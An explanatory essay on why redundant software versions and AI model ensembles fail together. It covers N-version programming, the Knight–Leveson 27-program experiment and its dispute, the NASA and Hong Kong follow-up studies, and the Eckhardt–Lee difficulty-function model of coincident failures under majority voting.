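# Why redundant AI models fail together: coincident-failure models of design diversity applied to ensembles

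## Redundancy and the assumption of independent failure

Redundancy means giving one job to several components so that the system keeps working when one fails. Airliners carry several flight computers, and a nuclear plant has more than one channel that can shut down the reactor. AI developers now do something similar when they ask several models the same question and take the most common answer. An extra component helps only when it works and the others fail. If the components always fail together, the extra ones add cost without making the system more reliable.

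Software engineers tried to avoid such joint failures through design diversity. They had different people each write a program for the same job, instead of installing copies of one program. Researchers in the 1980s worked out why programs written separately still tend to fail together, and their theory also applies to groups of AI models.

### N-version programming

The best-known form of design diversity is N-version programming, in which N teams each write a complete program from the same specification without talking to one another. All N programs run on every input, and a voting routine returns the majority output. Each program is called a *version*, and the term also applies to each AI model when several models do the same job.

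According to Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, work on the method began at the University of California, Los Angeles, in early 1975 under the name "redundant programming". It got its present name within about two years. The idea is much older. Avizienis quotes an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner, which recommends giving the same calculation to "separate and independent computers", preferably working by different methods. Charles Babbage wrote in 1837 that if two differently arranged calculations agree, we may be quite sure they are accurate. A majority vote relies on the same inference, that results which agree are correct.

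Much of the method is keeping the teams apart. The specification should state what the program must do but not how, because any hint about how to do it pushes every team towards the same design. Teams send their questions in writing to a coordinating team, which replies either to the team that asked or to all of them. These rules guard against what Avizienis calls "fault leaks", such as a casual conversation or a faulty compiler that everyone uses. A project can also require each team to use a different programming language or algorithm.

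The recovery block, an alternative scheme from the same years, runs one program, tests its output, and runs a second program only if the output fails. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) describes the two schemes as the initial proposals for using diversity to limit the impact of bugs.

Industry adopted diverse software with reservations. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists railway interlocking, Airbus flight controls and reactor protection among its uses. But according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), the Airbus aircraft did not depend on it for their airworthiness certificates, and Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing thought it would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which helps guard against mistakes in the requirements.

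### The argument from hardware

The argument that N versions should be highly reliable came from electronics. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) analyses a computer in which three identical modules do the same work and a circuit outputs the result given by at least two of them. Suppose each module works with probability R. All three work with probability R³, and exactly two work with probability 3R²(1 − R). The trio works in either case, so its reliability is the sum, 3R² − 2R³.

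The formula holds only if the modules fail independently, which Lyons and Vanderkulk state as an assumption. *Failure independence* means that the probability of a joint failure equals the product of the single failure probabilities. The assumption had a physical basis for hardware. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) write in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that hardware designers supposed that components share no design faults and fail mainly because each one degrades separately. For example, three transistors of the same make will usually burn out at different times.

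Unlike hardware wear, a program's faults are present from the time it is written, and copying the program copies them. Three copies therefore produce the same wrong output when given an input that triggers a fault. Having separate teams write their own versions was supposed to restore the independence that separate wear had provided in hardware.

The formula suggested more certainty than there was about how much independence the teams could restore. The founding conjecture of N-version programming, which Avizienis repeats in 1990, was only that independent work would greatly reduce the probability of identical faults in two or more versions. Bishop distinguishes this from the much stronger assumption that versions fail independently, so that the chance of both failing is the product of their failure probabilities. Reliability calculations need the stronger assumption, which can be false even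 if the conjecture is true.

### What the naive calculation promises

A *demand* is one input on which the system must give a correct output. For a reactor protection system, one demand may be a whole sequence of temperature and pressure readings; for a language model, it is a question and any accompanying text. Some demands are far more common than others, and the *demand profile* is the probability distribution of demands in use. The *failure probability* of a version, or of the whole system, is the chance that its final output is wrong on a demand drawn from this profile.

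An ordinary program that fails on a demand will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. Littlewood and colleagues still describe failure in terms of probability because it is uncertain which demands will arrive. A failure probability therefore applies to a program in a particular setting, and the same code can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another whose demands differ.

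A *majority vote* outputs what more than half of the versions give. If three versions are each wrong on 1% of demands and fail independently, the probability that two particular versions are wrong and the third is right is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.000099. There are three such pairs, so the probability that exactly two versions are wrong is 0.000297. The probability that all three are wrong is 0.000001. The vote therefore fails with probability 0.000298, which matches the hardware formula for R = 0.99. This is about 3 failures in 10,000 demands, compared with 100 for a single version. With five versions, the same reasoning gives about one failure in 100,000 demands.

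A *one-out-of-two system* is a pair of versions that fails only if both fail. The standard example is a plant protection system with two channels, either of which can order a shutdown on its own. If each channel misses 1% of the demands for a shutdown and the failures are independent, the pair has a failure probability of 0.0001. Even without independence, the pair cannot have a higher failure probability than either channel alone, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) observe in *Design Diversity*. Voting does not guarantee this, since under Lyons and Vanderkulk's formula a trio is less reliable than a single module once R drops below one half.

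Littlewood and colleagues argue that the failure rate of a redundant pair cannot be calculated from the failure rates of its two versions alone, so someone has to measure the pair itself. If the versions failed independently, two that each fail once in a thousand demands would fail together once in a million. Assuming independence appeals to people who have to vouch for a system because they would not need to test the pair.

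### Independent on each demand, dependent over all

The product rule can fail even when the teams work in complete isolation. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins that don't influence each other. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, so the product rule predicts two tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, because the same varying condition affects both coins.

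With software the demand plays the part of the condition, and the effect can be much larger. The table below uses invented figures for a job with only four possible demands. A finished program either fails on a given demand or does not, so "chance that a version fails" means the chance before anyone has written it, or equivalently the share of possible teams whose program would fail there. (Eckhardt and Lee built their model on this quantity, which later authors call the difficulty function.)

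| Demand | Share of all demands | Chance that a version fails | Chance that two versions both fail | Chance that at least two of three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0073 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0280 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.3520 |
| Average over the demand profile | | 0.01 | 0.0021 | 0.0048 |
| Product rule applied to the average | | | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

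In each of the first four rows, the versions are *conditionally independent*: once the demand is fixed, the chance that two fail is the square of the chance that one does. They are not independent over the whole demand profile. A version fails on 1% of demands, as in the earlier calculation, but two versions fail together about twenty times as often as the product rule predicts. The three-way vote fails on 0.48% of demands, so it roughly halves the error rate of a single version, whereas the naive calculation predicted a reduction by a factor of more than thirty.

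One version's failure makes another's more likely because it is evidence about the demand they both face. Before any failure, the chance that the next demand is D is 1%. Once the first version has failed, the chance that it was facing D is 40%, because D accounts for 0.004 of the total failure probability of 0.01. The second version faces the same demand, so its chance of failing rises from 1% to about 20%, even though no team copied another and no fault passed from one version to another.

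These are averages over all the versions that teams might write, so two particular programs could fail on entirely different demands and do better than independence predicts. But the general tendency is real. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written programs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts.

### Coincident failures and shared wrong answers

"Failing together" can mean two things, and which one matters depends on how the system combines its versions. A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more versions are wrong on the same demand, whether or not their outputs match. A *shared wrong answer* occurs when two or more versions give the same wrong output. Kim, Vouk and McAllister draw the same distinction in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting* and call shared wrong answers "identical-and-wrong".

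Suppose the correct output is 12. If one version gives 15 and another gives 19, that is a coincident failure. If both give 15, it is also a shared wrong answer. A one-out-of-two system fails in either case because neither output is correct. A system that compares the two outputs and raises an alarm when they differ will detect the failure in the first case but not in the second. Even in the first case, as Avizienis notes, two versions can reveal a disagreement but cannot settle it.

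A vote among three works in the same way. Outputs of 12, 15 and 19 contain no majority, so the voting routine can report that it has no answer. Outputs of 12, 15 and 15 give 15 a majority, so the system issues that wrong answer with no sign of an error. Kim and colleagues therefore call the first kind of failure safe and the second unsafe.

Whether "no majority" should count as a failure depends on what happens next. Eckhardt and Lee count it as one, with flight control in mind, where they assumed that no higher authority could take over in time. An advice service that can pass an unresolved question to a human expert might reasonably not count it. The figure of 0.0003 above includes every case in which at least two versions are wrong, so under independence it is an upper limit on how often the vote would produce a shared wrong answer.

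The number of possible outputs affects how often two wrong versions agree. When the only outputs are yes and no, two wrong versions always agree, so failing together and giving the same wrong answer are the same event. On a multiple-choice question with three wrong options, two wrong versions choosing among them at random would match one time in three. Chance matches are rare when the output is a long decimal number, so a shared wrong answer is strong evidence of a common cause. In *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) built a separate model for tasks with few possible outputs because versions can agree in a vote without being correct.

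### Redundancy with AI models

Voting on answers is the most familiar way to combine AI models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, calls taking the majority answer from several models a common heuristic. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) uses this method with three models of different architectures, on the reasoning that a prediction is probably correct if two of the three agree. When all three differ, the system uses their confidence scores instead.

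The voters need not be different models. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that the standard approach in competition mathematics is to have one model attempt a problem many times and take the most frequent answer. The justification comes from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 rather than from hardware redundancy, but it needs the same assumption of independence. If each attempt is right more than half the time and errors are independent, the majority converges on the right answer as attempts accumulate. But repeated attempts are close to copies of one program, because the model's systematic mistakes recur despite the randomness in its sampling.

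Some developers use panels of models to judge other models' work. *SLMJury* (2026) tests juries of three small language models that decide by majority whether an answer is correct. Since the verdict is binary, two judges that are wrong about the same answer outvote the third.

One model can also check another, much as a recovery block tests a program's output. An error then gets through only if the first model makes it and the second misses it, so the pair has the structure of a one-out-of-two system. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues for examining the reasoning behind the models' answers instead of only counting votes.

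N-version programming has also returned, with AI coding agents in place of independent human teams, which were always hard to recruit in large numbers. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) point out in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* that it is now straightforward to generate many programs from one specification while varying the agent, the underlying model and the programming language.

In all of these arrangements, the models' individual error rates show almost nothing about how much reliability the second or third model adds. If three models are each wrong on 1% of demands but no two are ever wrong together, a majority vote never fails. If all three are wrong on the same demands, the vote fails on 1% of demands, as often as a single model would. If their failures always come in pairs, with the third model right each time, the vote fails on 1.5% of demands, which is worse than using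 any one of the models alone.

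## Experiments with programs written by people

Engineers put separately written programs into aircraft and railway signals before anyone had tested whether such programs fail independently. Several research groups had built multiple versions of the same program by the early 1980s, but Knight and Leveson point out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that none had set out to test independence. Two groups had compared a pair of programs and treated agreement as proof that both were right, which hides any fault the two share.

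Bishop reports that in an early experiment on reactor shutdown software, flaws in the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the programmers' individual mistakes but left most of the faults from the specification, which several teams could have in common.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, gave the same specification to students in senior and graduate computer science classes. They collected 27 programs, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine.

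The task, known as the Launch Interceptor problem, is a small piece of an imaginary anti-missile system. A program reads up to 100 radar points and evaluates fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the results using rules that are also supplied as input, and decides whether to unlock the launch button. The problem came from an aerospace company. The Research Triangle Institute had already used it in a three-version experiment and found ambiguities in the specification, which Knight and Leveson could fix before their students saw it.

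The students all wrote in Pascal, and Knight and Leveson imposed no design method. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions by email, sending the answer to everyone if a question exposed a general flaw. Each student got fifteen sample inputs with correct outputs for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases, with a different set for each program. A common set would have removed the same faults from all the versions and made them look more independent than they were.

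Between May and September 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on one million randomly generated demands. They checked the outputs against a reference program that had already been run on several million test cases. On each demand, a program produced a 15-by-15 table of true-or-false values, a list of fifteen more and the launch decision, 241 values in all. A version failed if it crashed or if any of the 241 values differed from the reference program's. This comparison would have missed any fault that the reference program shared with all the versions, so any such fault would have made the count of coincident failures too low.

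The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 demands, just under 1%. On average, a program failed on about 700 demands in a million.

### Expected and observed coincident failures

To test independence, Knight and Leveson worked out how often two or more versions should fail on the same demand if they had nothing to do with each other. Let pᵢ be the failure probability of version i, estimated as its number of failures divided by a million. Under independence, the probability that no version fails is the product of all the success probabilities:

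P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The probability that version i alone fails is that product with the factor (1 − pᵢ) replaced by pᵢ. The sum of these probabilities over all 27 versions is P₁, the probability of exactly one failure. The probability of a coincident failure is then 1 − P₀ − P₁.

Knight and Leveson printed the formulas and each version's failure count but not the expected numbers. Putting the counts into the formulas gives these:

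| Versions failing on the same demand | Expected under independence | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| Exactly one | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| Two or more | 127 | 1,255 |

Coincident failures happened about ten times as often as they would have if the versions had failed independently. Two versions failed together on 551 demands, three on 343, and eight of the 27 on two demands. Under independence, three or more versions would fail on the same demand about once in two million demands, but this happened 704 times in one million.

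The formal test checks whether chance could explain the gap. If n is the number of demands and P is the probability of a coincident failure on each, the number of coincident failures should vary around nP with a standard deviation of √(nP(1 − P)), here about 11. The test statistic z is the difference between the observed and expected counts divided by that standard deviation. Any value above 2.33 rejects independence at the 99% level, and Knight and Leveson report z = 100.51 (the printed counts give about 100.2).

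A z of 100 leaves no doubt that the versions were dependent, but it is a poor measure of how dependent they were, because z grows with the number of demands. The same failure probabilities over 10,000 demands would have given a z of about 10.

Even the ratio of ten understates the problem for anyone who wants to run two or three versions, because it counts each demand once no matter how many versions fail on it. A demand on which eight versions fail adds only one to the 1,255, but it contains 28 pairs of failing versions. Counting pairs gives 4,550 joint failures against an expected 128, about 36 times as many.

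By the same counts, a single version failed on an average of 702 demands in a million. A majority vote among three versions picked at random from the 27 would have failed on about 37, counting every case where at least two are wrong. Redundancy would thus have reduced failures by a factor of 19. If the versions had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on about one demand in a million, a reduction by a factor of roughly 640.

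These are averages, and individual pairs varied widely. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 demands that version 8, from Virginia, failed on. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. Version 22, the least reliable of all, failed together with version 6 on 15 demands, compared with 11 expected under independence, so that pair looks close to independent.

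### What the faults were

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and by their first count about half involved two or more programs. The faults that appeared in only one program tended to be slips. In one case a programmer typed the wrong array index, so a function received the y-coordinate of the wrong point. The program still passed the acceptance test, and the mistake caused 1,297 failures in the million demands.

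The shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when the specification called for comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs had limited precision, and the cosine changes so little near 0 and 180 degrees that different angles can have the same computed cosine. More than one programmer also mishandled the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can lie in the same direction (an angle of zero) or in opposite directions (180 degrees), and these programmers forgot the second case. This omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed in all 37 of those cases.

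Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to errors in the code. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others, an explanation the Eckhardt–Lee model generalizes. The paper also reports different errors that caused failures on the same demands. Some special cases in the input were hard to handle in several parts of the solution, so two programmers could mishandle the same case in different places. Finding no bug in common would therefore not have shown that the programs failed independently.

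Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes in how the programs were developed would do little to reduce such faults. Prokop, writing at NASA, quotes them as including the use of different programming languages among those changes. They judged this from reading the faults. All 27 programs were written in Pascal, so the experiment could not compare languages.

Bishop describes a further cause, error masking, which can occur without any shared misunderstanding. Suppose a launch condition is true if any one group of radar points meets some criterion. A program that misjudges one group still gives the right answer if another group meets the criterion, so its mistake affects the output only when no other group does. Suppose this happens with probability q, and two versions misjudge the group independently, each with probability e. Each version then fails with probability eq, and both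 fail together with probability e²q. The product rule gives e²q², which is too small by a factor of 1/q. If q is one in ten, joint failures are ten times as common as the rule predicts, whatever the value of e.

The Launch Interceptor problem contains many conditions of this type, and Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case, with masking alone able to raise joint failures by a factor of ten or a hundred. This is a good reason not to apply the factor of 36 to other software, but it casts less doubt on the general finding, since most programs contain "or" conditions and branches that can mask errors.

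Programs can also fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In a follow-up to a reactor protection experiment, researchers switched individual faults on and off in pairs of programs and measured how often both programs failed together. Some pairs never did, because one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0.

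### The dispute over the method

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered the criticisms point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

The main criticism was that the students had not really done N-version programming. Avizienis wrote that the experiment lacked documented rules of isolation and a communication protocol, and that its numbers measured only a "casual programming process". Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed Avizienis's own published definition by having N versions written independently. They used the same protocol as UCLA, with written questions and broadcast answers, and some of their programmers were 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other. All the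 correlated failures involved versions from both universities, so communication within one class cannot explain them.

Critics also blamed poor programs and too little testing. But the programs rarely failed. Their average failure probability was 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an earlier UCLA experiment, though Knight and Leveson concede that the UCLA test cases may have been deliberately hard. The 200 acceptance cases came after the students' own testing and checked that the programs were fit for the experiment. More testing might not have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson cite Timothy Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They suggest that whoever designs the tests probably overlooks the same cases as the programmers.

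Mark Joseph, one of the former UCLA students, objected to the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failed whenever two versions were wrong, although a vote produces a wrong output only if the wrong versions agree. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no output when one is needed is also a failure, the view Eckhardt and Lee took of flight control. Their other reply holds even if a missing output is not counted as a failure. They repeated the vote separately for each element of the output and got identical results. Two versions wrong about different elements would each have been outvoted, so the versions that caused the system to fail must largely have been wrong about the same elements. Each element was either true or false, so versions that were wrong about the same element gave the same wrong answer.

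Avizienis also objected to the experiment's scale. He argued that the six-page Launch Interceptor specification left less room for diversity than the 64-page specification in UCLA's later flight-control experiment. Knight and Leveson thought the longer specification gave programmers fewer choices, because its length came from prescribing algorithms and intermediate results. Both tasks were tiny by industrial standards, and Knight and Leveson had said in their original paper that their results covered only small pieces of a large system, where many faults arise in the connections between modules.

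Another concern about the experiment was its use of students. Of the 27 programmers, 21 had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. The UCLA experiment had also used students, though it paid them and had them work in pairs over a summer. Knight and Leveson replied that one participant with more than ten years of professional scientific programming had faults that correlated with those of a student with no professional experience. They also guessed that professionals' mistakes might be less random than students', which would make their programs fail together more often. One programmer and a guess are weak evidence, so the results can't be used to estimate how dependent failures are in industrial software. But the experiment tested the assumption that separately developed programs fail independently, and a single fair counterexample is enough to show that this cannot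 be taken for granted.

Finally, the critics said that UCLA's flight-control experiment had produced a different result, with only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that this was a count of faults, while independence is a property of failures. UCLA had not published failure rates for those programs or tested for independence, so it had no result that contradicted theirs.

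I think the reply's statistical argument is hard to fault, but it does not settle whether a stricter process would have produced less dependence. Later evidence is mixed. Bishop describes an experiment that the University of Iowa and Rockwell ran under a refined version of UCLA's rules. No fault appeared in more than two of the twelve versions. The average trio failed about 13 times less often than a single version, or 58 times less often when the voting system could also correct a version's errors during the run. Shared faults were rarer, but the gain from voting alone was no larger than for the Knight–Leveson programs.

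Avizienis even disputed the word "experiment", arguing that nobody could repeat the procedure. But Knight and Leveson had published the full specification, and in 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave it to AI coding agents, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N version programming* (2026) recounts.

### The NASA experiment and a repetition in Hong Kong

NASA ran a larger experiment in 1985, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt et al., 1991). Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics, were both co-authors. Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified twenty versions of a program for an aircraft's navigation system. The program estimates acceleration from eight sensors and has to identify and ignore any that are broken. After 75 acceptance tests and 1,196 certification tests, the versions ran on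 more than 900,000 operational cases.

They did not fail independently either. Published accounts disagree on how much a trio of versions reduced the failure rate. Knight and Leveson's reply, written before the NASA paper appeared, lists average failure rates of 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, a 30-fold improvement. Bishop, reviewing the published paper, gives an unbiased estimate of only a 4-fold improvement. I trust the later figure more. Trios also varied widely. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% masked every failure, while about one in ten cut the failure rate by 20% or less. A project that builds only three versions can't easily tell which kind of trio it has.

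Most of the poor trios contained near-identical faults that came from misreading the specification or not understanding the problem. But two dissimilar faults in the part that detects broken sensors also caused bursts of joint failures. Both made the program use the wrong set of sensors and tended to show up when a sensor broke.

*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, also a study of twenty programs, is more encouraging about the faults themselves. System testing exposed 61 distinct faults, of which seven were similar across programs, and the common faults spanned as many as 14 programs. Most were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them easily. The two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification. These results support the view that careful testing and a good specification can remove many of the faults that versions share.

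In 2002 a group in Hong Kong gave the NASA problem to 34 new teams, each of four undergraduates, who wrote in C instead of Pascal and worked from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) compared the two projects in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Some of the same mistakes appeared in both, although the projects were seventeen years apart. Eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams left out the required step of cutting the sensor readings down to 12 bits. One group of display errors affected 13 of the 34 Hong Kong versions during development.

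The finished Hong Kong programs did much better. After acceptance, 30 of the 34 never failed in 100,000 random demands. The other four failed 618, 2,760, 2 and 1,351 times, and there were 57 coincident failures. Cai and colleagues take the low number of coincident failures as support for N-version programming.

The versions failed together 57 times in total, close to the roughly 63 that the product rule predicts for independent versions. But the individual pairs do not look independent. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, against an expected 8, while versions 22 and 29 never did, against an expected 17. Positive and negative dependence happened to cancel, which shows that a total can match independence even when the pairs behind it don't. This is thin evidence about other programs, because so few versions failed and one of them contained hard-coded answers for particular test cases.

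### Three ordinary programs or one good one

In 1997, Les Hatton considered whether a project should spend its money on one excellent program or on N versions. He accepted that shared errors make N versions less reliable than N independent ones would be. But he concluded from data on existing systems that the N-version approach was still significantly better than a single good version, and that its advantage would probably grow.

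The Knight–Leveson counts show why this is plausible. The average trio failed on 37 demands in a million, and only eight of the 27 programs did better alone. A buyer who could pick one of those eight would not need voting, which protects buyers who cannot tell a good program from a mediocre one. Telling them apart would have been hard, because all 27 had passed their acceptance tests, and even the worst program had about one chance in seven of passing 200 random cases. The programmers couldn't have helped much, since their estimates of their programs' reliability ran from 0.75 to 1.0 and most were too low.

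The comparison leaves out the extra cost of writing three programs. Nobody in the Knight–Leveson experiment spent three times the effort on a single version to see how good it would get. Bishop compares the two options by the chance of getting fault-free programs. On the pessimistic assumption that faulty versions always share their faults, a trio is no safer than one program if each program has an even chance of being fault-free. At a 90% chance the trio carries about a third of the risk, and at 99% about a thirtieth. Diversity therefore reduces risk by the largest factor when the programs are already good, so it cannot replace careful development. Bishop also notes that the money saved by writing one program could go into testing and analysing it, which might make it as safe as the trio.

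### Thousands of programs, and what random tests can reach

Twenty-seven programs are enough to reject independence but too few to show in detail which demands are hard and how hard they are. Meine van der Meulen and Miguel Revilla overcame this limit by using programs that people had submitted to an online programming contest. Chen and May (2014), in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution*, describe the collection as thousands of programs for one common specification. With that many, a researcher can measure the share of programs that fail on a single demand, and can form far more pairs than any laboratory could afford to commission.

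Chen and May consider the programs too simple, and the number of versions far too large, to represent realistic practice, but they credit the study with revealing some general principles of diversity. They also caution that an average over many pairs of programs does not describe the particular pair an engineer has installed.

Random tests also don't find all faults equally well. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes work with Paul Ammann that mapped the regions of input where some of the Launch Interceptor programs failed. The regions were solid, with no correct answers inside them, but they differed enormously in size. Ammann and Knight varied the coordinates in steps of 0.2 to draw one region and needed steps of 0.000001 to draw another. A million random demands will hit the large regions many times and may miss the small ones.

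The test results also depend on the demand profile, and a different mix of demands could change how much the versions' failures overlap. Knight and Leveson generated their demands according to what people at Boeing considered realistic for the application. Each demand represented an unusual radar event, and if one occurred every ten minutes, a million would cover about twenty years of use. Since the reference program followed the same specification as the students' programs, no number of tests could reveal an error in the specification.

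Experiments are least able to test for independence in very reliable software, where independence would be most useful. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 demands. If they failed independently, they would fail together once in ten billion demands. Even if they failed together a hundred times as often, that would be only once in a hundred million demands, and a test of a million would almost certainly show no joint failures. American regulators require critical aircraft systems to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at that level, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak for engineers to adopt it as an axiom.

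## The Eckhardt–Lee model: some inputs are hard for every version

Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but their counts don't explain why keeping the programmers apart didn't prevent this. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, working at NASA's Langley Research Center, offered an explanation in a January 1985 memorandum and published it in a journal that December as *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software*. Their model uses the idea that some inputs are harder than others to derive formulas for how often versions fail together.

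### Which program, and which demand

When someone commissions a program and puts it to use, both the program the team will write and the demands it will receive are uncertain.

Eckhardt and Lee score a finished program on each demand x, with v(x) equal to 1 if the program fails and 0 if it gives the correct output. If Q(x) is the probability of x under the demand profile, the program's failure probability is the sum of Q(x)v(x) over all demands, which is the total probability of the demands it gets wrong. They assume that successive demands are independent draws from the same profile.

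The uncertainty about the program is less familiar. Eckhardt and Lee imagine a population of programmers who would write software to the specification. The population may be real, or it may be conceptual, representing what would happen if the same project ran many times. Commissioning a version amounts to drawing one at random from everything this population would write. The *difficulty function*, θ(x), is the proportion of the population whose programs fail on demand x, and therefore the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on x. Eckhardt and Lee themselves called it the "intensity of coincident errors".

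A demand can be difficult in this sense without looking complicated. In one of the contest problems that van der Meulen studied, each demand is a pair of numbers, i and j. About 26% of the first submissions returned 0 whenever i was larger than j, because their programmers had not thought to swap the two numbers. So θ is at least about 0.26 on every demand with i larger than j, although those demands are otherwise no harder than the rest.

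Averaging θ over the demand profile gives the probability that a random version fails on a random demand:

P(one version fails) = E[θ] = sum of Q(x)θ(x) over all demands

The rest of this section uses one invented example. On 99% of demands, θ is 0.001, so one team in a thousand would write a program that fails on any given one of them. On the remaining 1%, θ is 0.4. A single version then fails with probability 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.00499, or about one demand in 200. The hard 1% of demands account for 80% of that figure.

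### Two versions on the same demand

Eckhardt and Lee define "independently designed" versions as a random sample from the population, so knowing which program one team wrote does not help predict which program another team wrote. They stress that this definition makes only the selection of versions independent. Whether the versions also fail independently is a separate question, which a short derivation from the model settles.

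On a fixed demand x, two versions both fail with probability θ(x)², because the draws are independent. Averaging over the demand profile gives E[θ²], the mean of the squares. The product rule would give E[θ]², the square of the mean. The difference between these two quantities is the definition of variance, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

In the example, E[θ²] is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.4², which is 0.0016. The product rule gives 0.00499², or 0.000025. Two versions therefore fail together about 64 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The pair fails about one-third as often as a single version, but the product rule predicts that it would fail only about 1/200 as often.

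Dividing the joint probability by E[θ] gives the chance that the second version fails once the first has failed. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, write it as

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]

which comes to 0.32 in the example, compared with 0.005 before anything has failed. The Knight–Leveson counts show a similar jump on a smaller scale. A version failed on 0.07% of demands overall, but on about 1.8% of those where another version, picked at random, had failed.

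### When failures would be independent

A variance cannot be negative, so under this model two versions fail together, on average, at least as often as the product rule predicts. The two rates are equal only if Var(θ) is zero, which requires θ to have the same value on every demand that occurs. Eckhardt and Lee prove this for any number of versions.

It would be strange to expect a constant θ in software, because teams would then be as likely to get the simplest demand wrong as the most awkward one. If the profile includes some demands that every team handles correctly, θ is 0 for those demands, so a constant θ would have to be 0 everywhere. Failures could then be independent only if no team ever made a mistake. Anyone who multiplies average failure probabilities is assuming a constant θ, knowingly or not, because replacing θ(x) with its average turns Eckhardt and Lee's formulas into the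 familiar ones from hardware.

Whether versions fail independently depends on how much θ varies across demands, not on how reliable the versions are. If θ were 0.4 on every demand, the versions would fail 40% of the time, but independently. In the worked example, they are right 99.5% of the time, yet their failures are strongly dependent. Eckhardt and Lee therefore warn against treating a low intensity as a sign of independence.

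A project that plans to run several versions has more reason than most to look for the demands that many teams get wrong. Suppose testing removes every fault that causes failures on ordinary demands but none that causes failures on hard ones. A single version then fails with probability 0.004 instead of 0.00499. The pair still fails with probability 0.0016, and the ratio of that probability to the product rule's prediction rises from 64 to 100. If the testers instead reduce θ on the hard demands from 0.4 to 0.04 and leave the ordinary demands alone, the failure probability of a single version falls by a factor of 3.6 and that of the pair by a factor of 94.

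Popov and Littlewood treat testing more generally. If testers detect every failure and programmers correct every fault behind it, θ cannot rise on any demand. But its variance may rise or fall, and the conditions under which it falls are unknown. Van der Meulen found that pairs of contest programs drawn from the full, unreliable pool failed almost independently, but that dependence increased as the worst programs were discarded. Pairs of the better programs still improved on a single version by a factor of around 100, though independence would have given more.

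The assumption that versions fail independently on a given demand favors design diversity. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that even advocates of diversity might regard this independence as an unattainable ideal. Real projects can violate the assumption, for instance by running all the versions through the same tests. Testing then removes each version's faults on the demands in the test suite and leaves those the suite missed, so the versions are no longer independent draws from the population. But a mistake in a common specification fits easily into the model, because θ is close to 1 on the demands the mistake affects.

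### Majority votes

A majority vote among N versions, with N odd, fails when at least m = (N + 1)/2 of them are wrong. On a fixed demand the versions fail independently, so the number of wrong versions follows the binomial distribution. The probability that the vote fails on a demand with difficulty θ is

h(θ; N) = sum, for k from m to N, of C(N, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

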